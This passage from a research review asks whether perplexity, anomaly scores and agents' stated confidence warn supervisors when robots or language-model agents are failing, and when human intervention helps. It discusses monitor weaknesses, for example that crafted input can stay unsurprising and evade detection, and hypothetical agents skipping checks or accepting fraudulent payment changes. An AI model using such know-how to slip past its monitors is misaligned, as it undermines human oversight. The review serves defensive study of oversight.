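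FARM is less exposed to this problem because Pei and colleagues cut all simulated runs of a task to the same length. Pooling results from several tasks can still inflate the score, because if longer tasks fail more often, run length helps predict failure. But FARM's AUROC was almost the same whether they pooled the tasks (0.857) or averaged the separate results (0.853), so the mix of tasks explains little of it. The AUROC was already 0.75 after a quarter of the allotted steps. This is the best evidence here for an early signal, although it required labelled failures from the same tasks.

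Li, Fan and colleagues also compared a monitor that used the robot's movements and actions with one that scored the novelty of its camera images as well. In 1,248 new simulated episodes of fixed length, adding the images raised the AUROC by 0.0035. They had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. They tested only two simple tasks and one way of scoring images, so a better visual monitor could add more.

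It remains untested whether the alarms come early enough to be useful and whether acting on them would help. Testing the timing would require marking when each failure began and checking that the alarm came before it was too late to act, but most of these studies label only the outcome of the whole run. The effect of acting on an alarm is unknown because the audit relies on recorded or uninterrupted runs, in which nobody stopped the robot or took over. A person who responds to an alarm might save the run, but might also interrupt one of the many that would have succeeded.

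## Does perplexity warn that a language-model agent is in trouble?

An agent built on a language model already has a surprise signal, because the model gives a probability to every token, whereas a robot's monitor has to learn what normal readings look like. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. The perplexity of what the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, might reveal that the input is unfamiliar. The perplexity of what it writes might reveal that it is unsure what to do. These uses need separate evidence, because an agent can handle an unfamiliar email with confidence and hesitate over a routine one.

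### What counts as unfamiliar text

The meaning of "in-distribution" is clear for a model trained only on pictures of clothing, but hard to pin down for one trained on much of the web. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, point out that developers often keep their training text secret, that even open collections are too large to summarise, and that a small sample of such varied text could easily be biased. Many developers also fine-tune a general model by training it further on a narrower collection. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, argue that this practice calls for re-examining what "in-distribution" means.

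A recipe, for example, is familiar to any model trained on the web. It is unlike the contracts that a firm used to fine-tune a legal assistant, and it is out of place in the inbox of an agent that processes invoices. Someone supervising the invoice agent cares mostly about whether a message is out of place in that inbox, but perplexity under a general model is closer to a measure of how familiar the text is to a model trained on the web.

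Perplexity also mixes rare wording with unfamiliar content. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, describe a text by two groups of features. Semantic features $s$ help to decide the right answer, and background features $b$, such as style and genre, do not. If the groups are independent, the surprisal of a text is a sum:

$$-\log p(x) = -\log p(b) - \log p(s).$$

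Suppose an agent handles refunds. A normal refund request in heavy slang might have 60 bits of surprisal from its wording and 5 from its content, for a total of 65. A request in standard business English to send all customer records to an outside address might have 30 bits from its wording and 20 from its content, for a total of 50. The second request's content is about 33,000 times less likely, but the first request has the higher total surprisal.

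Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity under GPT-2, a small early language model, with the confidence of a classifier of similar size. Both models had trained on the familiar collection. These are six of their 14 pairs, with AUROCs for detecting the unfamiliar texts and the change in the classifier's accuracy where the task stayed the same:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Classifier's low confidence | Change in accuracy |
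|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five common topics | News on other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | – |
| Encyclopedia entries of four kinds | Entries of other kinds | 0.754 | 0.888 | – |
| Sentences from film reviews | Reviews of businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Sentences from film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 | −1.8 points |
| Inference questions (SNLI) | The same task in other genres (MNLI) | 0.967 | 0.756 | −12.2 points |
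| Inference questions (MNLI) | A similar task from another source (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 points |

Perplexity did better than the classifier's confidence on 11 of the 12 pairs in which mainly the background changed, and worse on both pairs with new topics. However, it detected business reviews and MNLI questions almost equally well, although the classifier labelled business reviews slightly more accurately than film reviews and its accuracy fell by 12 points on the MNLI questions. A person who received these alarms could not tell which were worth acting on. The classifier's confidence was close to chance at detecting the business reviews, which is reasonable for texts that it labelled correctly.

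The same study found that language models give repeated text misleadingly low perplexity because it is easy to predict. Agents reread their own history at every step, so if an agent has made the same failed search five times, the sixth copy will have very low perplexity.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

The correction that works best for text is again a ratio. To represent unfamiliar data, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the base model, the general model as it was before fine-tuning. Their score is

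$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)},$$

with high values meaning unfamiliar. Like the background model that Ren and colleagues trained on altered DNA, the base model cancels out whatever makes a text easy for both models to predict.

Anyone who has fine-tuned an open model already has both halves of the ratio. These are results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, where likelihood means the fine-tuned model's probability for the whole text:

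| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) | Two other kinds of request | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Requests of 150 kinds (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Business emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
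| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trace the 0.008 in the top row to text length, although it resembles the house-number result for images. Newsgroup posts are much longer than sentences from film reviews, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. For example, a post of 200 tokens at 3 bits each has a surprisal of 600 bits, while a review sentence of 20 tokens at 5 bits each has 100. Perplexity would correctly rank the review sentence as more surprising, at 32 compared with 8 for the post. So the top row is strong evidence against raw likelihood but much weaker evidence against perplexity.

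The ratio was the weaker detector on text messages because spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also assigns those spellings low probability, so the ratio cancels out the feature that distinguishes the spam. When the researchers fine-tuned the second model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000, but that requires examples of what the monitor is meant to detect.

Short questions were harder to classify. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, with competition problems as the familiar texts and general yes-or-no questions as the unfamiliar ones. The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Letting the model answer first gave the detector more text to score. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath divided the 30 states that have them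 by 50 and gave the final answer as 30. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.751 in the same test, but fell to 0.131 for a model fine-tuned on legal text. Only the ratio for the answer alone was above chance in every test, and it reached just 0.614 in the MetaMath test. A designer without unfamiliar examples to test on could easily choose the wrong version.

Ratios also matter for detecting machine-written text. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing, but formal human prose is also easy to predict. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) found that one detector gave the median formal essay by a native speaker a 99.5% chance of being machine-written. Smirnov also measured how often various scores rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The rate was 0.675 for plain surprisal and 0.907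 for a score based on how highly the model ranked each word. It was 0.454 for Binoculars and 0.328 for Fast-DetectGPT, which both compare a text's likelihood with what the model would expect for similar text.

Smirnov's explanation is that the best test would divide the text's probability under machine authorship by its probability under human authorship, and absolute perplexity leaves out the second probability. Adding it back step by step stopped formal writers' text from being falsely flagged as machine-written. But a value of 0.328 is still some way from neutral, and means that Fast-DetectGPT leans towards flagging informal writers' text instead.

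Smirnov found that correcting the grammar of essays by non-native writers, without changing their content, raised by 0.15 to 0.21 a detector's estimate that a machine had written them, because the corrected text was more typical. An agent's monitor would instead treat high perplexity as the warning, so it would presumably raise more false alarms for customers with imperfect grammar than for customers who asked for the same thing in polished English.

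### Typical requests instead of probable words

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses text embeddings instead of token probabilities. It defines "in-distribution" as acceptable use, represented by about 40,000 harmless instructions. Three pretrained networks turn each text into embeddings. For every new text, the method measures how it sits among its nearest neighbours, for example whether it falls inside the neighbourhood of any harmless instruction. It then flags texts whose measurements would be unusual for harmless ones. Embeddings are closer to a request's meaning than its wording is, and the method needs no harmful examples.

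On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version of the method had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994. At a threshold that caught 95% of the toxic texts, it flagged between 2% and 19% of harmless instructions. A distance-based score that Ren and colleagues proposed in 2022 had AUROCs of only 0.556 to 0.653 on the same collections. The method's results varied much more on six collections meant to test defences against misuse of a model, with AUROCs from 0.580 to 0.958. On the two hardest, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful requests also flagged 88% of the harmless ones.

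The high scores may partly reflect a difference in genre. The harmless texts were all instructions to an assistant, while many of the toxic ones were social media posts and comments, so a detector that simply recognised social media posts would do well on this test. The method also gave stable results in 14 languages after training only on English, but if the harmless comparison texts were in English, a detector that flagged every other language would also score well. The result on OR-Bench, which tests whether a safety filter refuses harmless requests that look risky, is more informative. The AUROC there was 0.934, and the method flagged 25% of the harmless requests at the 95% threshold.

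Ganguly and colleagues assume that a harmful request must depart from typical language. The weaker results suggest that many do not. In general, anyone who can shape an agent's input can also keep it unsurprising.

### Perplexity of the agent's own words

The perplexity of an agent's output should rise when the model spreads its probability over several continuations. But those continuations may differ only in wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer, yet a model split among them looks uncertain. Perplexity can also be low when the model is wrong. Even on single multiple-choice questions about common sense, Liu and colleagues found that the perplexity of a small Llama model's reasoning separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.632.

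The most direct test on agents is *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026). It gave five open-weight models, ranging from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The models worked on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt. About 62% of the attempts failed.

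The researchers recorded the perplexity of the model's output at every step, along with three related measures, such as the surprisal of its least expected token. They also asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones at the last step. Low confidence or high perplexity counts as a sign of failure.

| Model | Confidence, BrowseComp | Confidence, Chinese version | Confidence, HLE | Perplexity, BrowseComp | Perplexity, Chinese version | Perplexity, HLE |
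|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.921 | 0.867 | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.692 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.763 | 0.853 | 0.752 | 0.601 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.915 | 0.854 | 0.744 | 0.816 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.906 | 0.860 | 0.862 | 0.745 | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.790 | 0.575 | 0.534 | 0.547 |

Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.481 to 0.853, with a mean of about 0.67, and was never much better than chance for the largest model, Kimi K2.6. Perplexity averaged over the whole run did even worse. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on the Chinese questions, its AUROC was 0.273, so failed runs usually had lower average perplexity than successful ones. This may be because a model that keeps trying similar searches writes predictable text.

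These figures describe runs that have already finished. Halfway through a run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Classifiers that combined the signals did no better than stated confidence alone. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

At the halfway point, an alarm triggered by confidence below 80 would have caught 62% of failing runs, and 68% of its alarms would have been correct. That is hardly better than raising an alarm on every run, which would be correct 62% of the time. At the last step, the same threshold would have caught 46% of failures, with 95% of alarms correct. Raising the threshold to 90 would have caught 76% of failures, with 88% of alarms correct.

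### Path switching

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to path switching, when an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In their example, the agent must identify someone who was headmaster of a school from the 1940s to the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. It switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then combined the two criteria (55%). That search led to the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and confidence rose to 85%, 90% and 95% over the last three steps. A monitor that checked at the fourth of the seven steps would have recorded the run's lowest confidence.

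The 55% was justified, because the model had to state how likely each action was to bring in useful information, and its early searches were unlikely to find any. The early signal stayed weak when one of the Qwen models was asked instead, in two different ways, for the chance of a correct final answer.

To find switches, the researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 in the steps just before the last switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern also held within groups of questions of similar difficulty, which matters because hard questions could cause both more switching and poorer signals. For questions of medium difficulty, the AUROC rose from 0.539 just before the last switch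 to 0.821 five steps after it.

This is reasonable evidence for the explanation, but five steps after the last switch, the agent is also five steps closer to the end and may have seen more of the evidence it needs. And nobody watching a live run can tell whether a switch is the last one.

Results on command-line tasks independently support this. An agent that has changed files can't abandon a plan as easily as one that has only read web pages. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents switched plans about twice per run on average. Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.655 to 0.781 for the three models tested. Early warning may therefore be more feasible for agents that change things, whose mistakes are also harder to undo.

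For research tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. They compared two existing methods. One interrupts the agent whenever its confidence drops below 80 and makes it reflect. The other waits for the answer and, if confidence is below 90, restarts the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, restarting was more accurate for both models and all three benchmarks in the comparison. The advice applies only to tasks that can be repeated, such as web searches, so it wouldn't help an agent that has already sent a payment.

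### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small counterexample that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that the whole run succeeds. This can happen even when the task needs every step to succeed and the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated at every step. Confidence is calibrated if, among all the steps to which the agent gives 80%, about 80% succeed.

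An agent takes two steps, and the same toss of a fair coin determines the result of both. The agent gives each step a confidence of 1/2, which is exactly right, and the product is 1/4. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. The step confidences are identical in the two cases. What they leave out is the covariance, which measures how far the two outcomes go together:

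$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are 1 for success and 0 for failure. The covariance is +1/4 in the first case and −1/4 in the second. For an agent, the coin might be whether it has understood the customer. If it has, everything it does next tends to work, and if it hasn't, everything tends to fail.

Errors do cluster in practice. Lin and colleagues ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get through them without an error, but 62% did. Agents can also recover from mistakes, and when they do, the product of the step success rates doesn't estimate the share of runs that succeed.

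Asking the agent directly for its chance of completing the task avoids the multiplication. To see what such forecasts add, Lin and colleagues compared them with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. These are AUROCs over all steps of all runs:

| Task | Model | Stated chance of success | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, short look-up questions | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 |
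| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit, as in the robot tests where elapsed time predicted failure better than the monitors did. The Llama model's forecasts were misleading there because it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, most runs had exactly three steps, so the step count could do little to distinguish them, and the small difference in the top row could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, ranked its HotpotQA runs clearly better than the step count did, which scored 0.495, or about chance. But the chances of success it stated were far too high at every step. Whether stated confidence predicts failure better than the step count evidently depends on the model and the task.

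These results are compatible with the mean of 0.85 in *Last Step Matters*. Li, Yu and colleagues compared runs at the same fraction of their length and found a strong signal only at the end. Lin and colleagues pooled every step, and most steps come before the end. In *Last Step Matters*, a second model that checked for repeated failed searches had an AUROC of 0.680 at the halfway point of BrowseComp runs, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own confidence. The number of elapsed steps might also explain part of this result, because longer runs have room for more failed searches.

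Correcting the forecasts after the fact can improve their calibration without making them better at separating successful runs from failed ones. Fitting a curve that maps the Llama model's stated chances of success to observed success rates reduced the calibration error to less than 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498, about chance level. The curve had moved nearly every forecast to the average success rate, so the forecasts matched that rate overall but barely differed between runs.

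Forecasts in all four tests also became too optimistic late in the run. On ALFWorld, the Qwen model's stated chance of success was about 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. In runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through on average, and the model's stated confidence in that action averaged 86%. Only 10% of those runs went on to succeed. A monitor waiting for the agent to express doubt would usually have missed the first error.

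### Adding behaviour to surprisal

If an agent can write predictable text while going round in circles, a monitor should also look for the circles. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, combine surprisal with signs of trouble in a conversation between an agent, its tools and a user. TRACER computes up to four numbers at each step $t$:

- $U_t$ is the average surprisal of the tokens that carry content. It leaves out common function words, pure numbers and tokens that the model found very predictable.
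- $D_{\text{rep}}$ measures repetition. It compares the agent's message with its recent ones and multiplies the similarity in meaning by the overlap in words. A list of different flights has similar meanings but different words, so it scores lower than a loop.
- $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the distance in meaning between a tool call and the tool's reply.
- $D_{\text{user}}$ is the distance in meaning between the agent's message and the user's answer.

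The risk of a step is the largest of these after weighting:

$$r_t = \max(U_t,\ \alpha D_{\text{rep}},\ \beta D_{\text{tool}},\ \gamma D_{\text{user}}).$$

The score for the run is $(1-w)$ times the average of the riskiest steps plus $w$ times the single highest risk. Suppose nine steps have a risk of 0.2 and one has a risk of 3. The ordinary average is only 0.48. If the score averages the riskiest fifth of the steps and $w$ is one half, it is $0.5 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2.3$. This addresses a weakness of perplexity, which can hide one very surprising token among many ordinary ones. However, the filter makes $U_t$ ignore numbers, so it can't detect a model's uncertainty about an account number.

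The researchers tested TRACER on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, using three closed models from Google and OpenAI. Its AUROC for predicting failure ranged from 0.673 to 0.809. It scored highest in all nine combinations of model and company, where the best competing scores ranged from 0.533 to 0.686. Taking the largest risk at each step always beat adding the risks together, though usually by less than 0.03.

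It is less clear how much the new signals add to surprisal. Performance usually fell when the researchers removed either everything derived from the agent or everything derived from the user. Neither test separates the filtered surprisal from the repetition and mismatch signals, so the improvement over older scores could come from any of them. The researchers also tuned the scoring on validation runs with known outcomes, so the method needs some labelled failures.

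With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER raised an alarm in the first fifth of the run for 97.3% of failed shop conversations, compared with 66% for the strongest alternative. These percentages count only failed runs, so an alarm that went off at the start of every conversation would score 100%. TRACER's AUROC for the same model and shop was 0.673. A detector that catches 97.3% of failures while flagging a share $f$ of successes has an AUROC of at least $0.973(1-f)$. If the alarms and the AUROC were based on the same score, TRACER therefore flagged at least 31% of successful conversations.

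### When the probabilities are missing

Perplexity also requires access to token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide. Li, Yu and colleagues limited their study to open-weight models for this reason. Some closed models do provide them, and Tayebati and colleagues obtained probabilities from all three they used. But an interface that returns probabilities for the tokens a model writes may not return them for the tokens it reads, which a monitor would need to detect unfamiliar inputs. When token probabilities are missing, TRACER drops $U_t$ and relies on the other three numbers.

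A designer could instead compute perplexity with a separate open model, but that measures how well the substitute predicts the text, which may differ from how well the agent's own model does. Smirnov's experiments suggest that the difference can be large. A detector could still tell human and machine texts apart with an AUROC of 0.83 when they had equal perplexity under an outside model. Its AUROC fell to 0.58 when the texts were equally typical by the detector's own internal measure, which suggests that the outside model's perplexity left out most of what the detector was responding to.

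Another option is to train a monitor on the text of past runs, which requires no access to the agent's probabilities. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to read an unfinished run by a team of agents and predict whether it will fail. During training, they repeatedly alter the monitor's weights slightly to make prediction harder, then teach it to predict correctly despite the changes. The monitor scored above 90% on a weighted measure of accuracy on two benchmarks.

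Such a monitor learns from labelled outcomes, so it can recognise signs of failure that are not surprising, but someone has to collect those outcomes first. The researchers tried to get more of them with little effort by editing one action or tool reply in a recorded run and letting the agents continue. But 86% of the continuations from failed runs succeeded, so the old labels no longer applied.

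## Do surprise alarms go off when a human is needed?

An alarm that predicts failure is useful to a supervisor only if stepping in would change the result. Whether surprise can find such moments depends on how often harm and unfamiliarity coincide. Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | It pays a regular supplier the usual amount. | It pays without checking the purchase order, as the clerks it learned from usually did. |
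| **Unfamiliar** | A regular supplier sends an invoice in a new layout. | A message from an unknown address changes a supplier's bank account, and the agent accepts it. |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag everything in the bottom row, but the company needs checks on the cases in the right-hand column. Flagging the new layout takes some of a reviewer's time. Missing the skipped purchase order is worse, because no improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs would reveal it.

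Suppose the clerks skipped the purchase order check 98% of the time, and the agent has learned this habit exactly. Skipping the check then has a surprisal of 0.03 bits, and doing it has a surprisal of 5.6 bits. An alarm on surprising actions would go off on the rare occasions when the agent does the job properly.

### Asking after the coin

A wrong goal can be as hard to detect as a bad habit. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates an earlier finding that such an agent learns to reach the end of the level and typically ignores a coin placed in the middle. Varying the coin's position during training fixed the problem, even when the coin stayed within the rightmost 20% of the level, but an engineer has to think of that variation first.

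In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent would ask for help in time. They let it hand single steps to an expert agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Five versions of the trigger used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as the entropy of its action probabilities. With each of the five, the agent collected the coin more often than it did without help. But it made most of its requests at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely asked when it met the coin.

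The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the screen image, but its requests for help weren't correlated with the coin's appearance. When each method was allowed help on the same share of steps, asking at random did about as well as this detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests did well because some came early, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

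Two controllers were trained directly on the test levels, which a real designer could not do, to find out what a good trigger would need. The controller that received the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The one that received only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The agent's features probably don't represent the coin at all, so a monitor that reads them can't distinguish a level with the coin in the middle from an ordinary one, though a person would find the coin's position unfamiliar.

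Random asking also did well in a broader test. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each method's score was the reward it earned minus a penalty for every step the expert took. No method was best in more than three environments, and random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on the agent's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. In 10 environments, a controller trained on the test conditions did much better than any of the ordinary methods, which shows that they could be improved substantially. The scores don't separate requests made before a mistake from those made after it, so the evidence on timing comes from CoinRun alone.

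Asking for help at random would do much worse if the agent rarely needed it. To catch 90% of a few scattered mistakes, the agent would have to hand over 90% of all steps to a human.

### Whether stepping in would change the outcome

Lin and colleagues give a formal version of the need for oversight, which they take from a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The *intervention advantage* of an action $i$, such as asking a person, is

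$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t],$$

where $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$ and $U$ is the value of the final outcome. Someone should step in when this difference exceeds the cost of doing so.

The advantage of a human check can vary widely even when the risk of failure is the same. Suppose the invoice agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would correct 90% of its errors. If the agent is about to send $1,000 that nobody could recover, a check is worth $0.2 \times 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 180$ dollars. If it is about to file a document, and a misfiled document would cost $5 to sort out later, a check is worth 90 cents. If it has already sent the $1,000, a check is worth nothing, although the chance that the payment was wrong is still 20%.

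A threshold on risk is enough when declining to answer carries a fixed penalty. Under a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, a classifier should then decline whenever its probability of error is above that penalty. Later work on *learning to defer* replaced the fixed penalty with the expected loss of the expert who takes over, plus a penalty for asking. An uncertain agent should then keep a case if the expert would do no better, as might happen if the reviewer can see only the same blurred scan of an invoice. An agent that acts over many steps can wait for more evidence about whether it needs help, but the advantage of waiting can disappear once it does something irreversible.

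Risk is much easier to measure than intervention advantage, because a recorded run shows whether the agent failed but not what would have happened if someone had stepped in. Lin and colleagues note that intervention advantage has no standard estimators or benchmarks yet. One practical way to estimate it is to run the same tasks with and without intervention.

### Predicting failure without preventing it

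Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this with a critic, a small language model trained to predict from an unfinished run whether an agent will fail. On held-out tasks its AUROC was 0.936, far above most surprise signals. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested each response with and without correcting the critic's probabilities for overconfidence. The table gives the success rate without intervention, then the success rate with the best of these four versions.

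| Agent's model | HotpotQA (look-up questions) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interruptions can rescue a failing run, but they can also ruin one that would have succeeded. If $p$ is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those that it rescues, and $d$ the share of the successful ones that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

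$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen agent failed about 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and intervention helped slightly. For MiniMax, Vasudev and colleagues report a ratio of disruption to recovery of 7.3 to 1, which puts the break-even point at 88%. It failed only 36% of the HotpotQA tasks.

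The researchers estimate that even a critic that predicted failure perfectly would have raised success by only 4 to 8 percentage points. A competent person who takes over should rescue more runs than an automatic warning does, so the measured rates are weak evidence about human oversight. But the formula still applies when a person takes over. A designer who knows only that a surprise signal has a high AUROC still needs $r$ and $d$, and could estimate both with a small trial.

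### How many alarms are worth raising

Most alarms may be false, even if every correct one prevents a loss. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 steps, of which 1,000 need a human check, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. The detector raises 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about 1.8% of its alarms are correct. Reviewing all 50,850 alarms at one minute each would take about 850 hours.

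The 90% catch rate is generous for a surprise signal because it covers all steps that need a check, and some of those may be familiar. If only half of the 1,000 steps that need a check are unfamiliar, a signal that flags 90% of unfamiliar steps and the usual 5% of familiar ones catches 475 of the 1,000. Under 1% of its alarms would then be for steps that need a check.

Whether 1.8% is too low depends on the costs. If a check costs $c$ and prevents a loss $H$ when the step needed one, an alarm is worthwhile when

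$$P(\text{needs a check} \mid \text{score}) > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If a check costs $1, the probability has to exceed 2% when the loss is $50, but only 0.2% when the loss is $500. Suppose raising the detector's threshold reduces the share of steps it catches from 90% to 60% and its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%. The table shows the losses prevented minus the cost of all checks over the million steps.

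| Loss that a check prevents | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $24,405 | −$5,850 | −$950,000 |
| $500 | $294,405 | $399,150 | −$500,000 |
| $20,000 | $11,994,405 | $17,949,150 | $19,000,000 |

The strict threshold flags about 0.6% of steps and the loose one about 5%. The loose threshold is better when a check prevents a loss of more than about $151, and above about $9,500 the company should check every step. So no single alarm rate is best for everything an agent does. An agent that both files documents and sends payments should have a different threshold for each, even if it uses the same surprise score for both.

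This calculation assumes that reviewers check the fifty-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first, and that every check costs the same. Both assumptions may be wrong when nearly all alarms are false.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

*Conformal calibration* lets an engineer set a threshold with a known false alarm rate. Suppose the engineer has surprise scores from 99 normal runs and will accept false alarms on 5% of normal runs. The threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the next normal run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold in only five of them. In general, with $n$ scores and a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

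$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, so it applies widely, but the guarantee is weak. A random number used as the score would satisfy the same guarantee while catching only 5% of the dangerous runs. The guaranteed 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With any one set of 99, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

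The guarantee no longer holds once the distribution shifts. Suppose normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1.645. If rain raises every score by 1 but the agent copes with it perfectly well, false alarms rise from 5% to 26% of runs. Fog can have the opposite effect because it smooths the camera image, and simple images tend to get high likelihood and therefore low surprise scores. If fog lowers every score by 1, alarms fall to 0.4% of runs even though the agent can see less. An engineer could recalibrate the threshold with runs in rain and fog, but this works only for conditions someone has already recorded.

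Agents also break the assumption even when their environment stays the same, because their steps are not independent draws. Even if each step had a valid 5% limit on false alarms, Lin and colleagues point out that the general limit for a run is the sum of the limits for its steps. After 20 steps that sum is 100%, which guarantees nothing. If the false alarms were independent, 64% of normal 20-step runs would have at least one. Calibrating on one score per run avoids this sum, but it still requires new runs to resemble the old ones.

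### Letting doubt trigger help

Perplexity can be a workable trigger when the helper is another machine. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) study a 7-billion-parameter language model that can run on a local device and hand any step to a larger model in the cloud. The small model reasons and proposes an action, and if that action's perplexity is above a threshold, the larger model chooses the action instead. For multi-step look-up questions, the thresholds they tried correspond to perplexities of only about 1.3 to 1.5, so the small model can hand over a step even when it is almost certain of every token.

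How long the model reasons affects how well this works. Long reasoning seemed to make the small model more confident in poor actions, so it failed to hand some steps to the larger model when it should have. On the look-up questions, adding deferral after full reasoning improved results only marginally. The method therefore includes a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to stop the reasoning once the intended action has settled. Perplexity measured at that point was a better indicator of when the larger model should take over. On a simulated household robot, this version earned more reward than deferral after full reasoning and used 64% fewer reasoning tokens.

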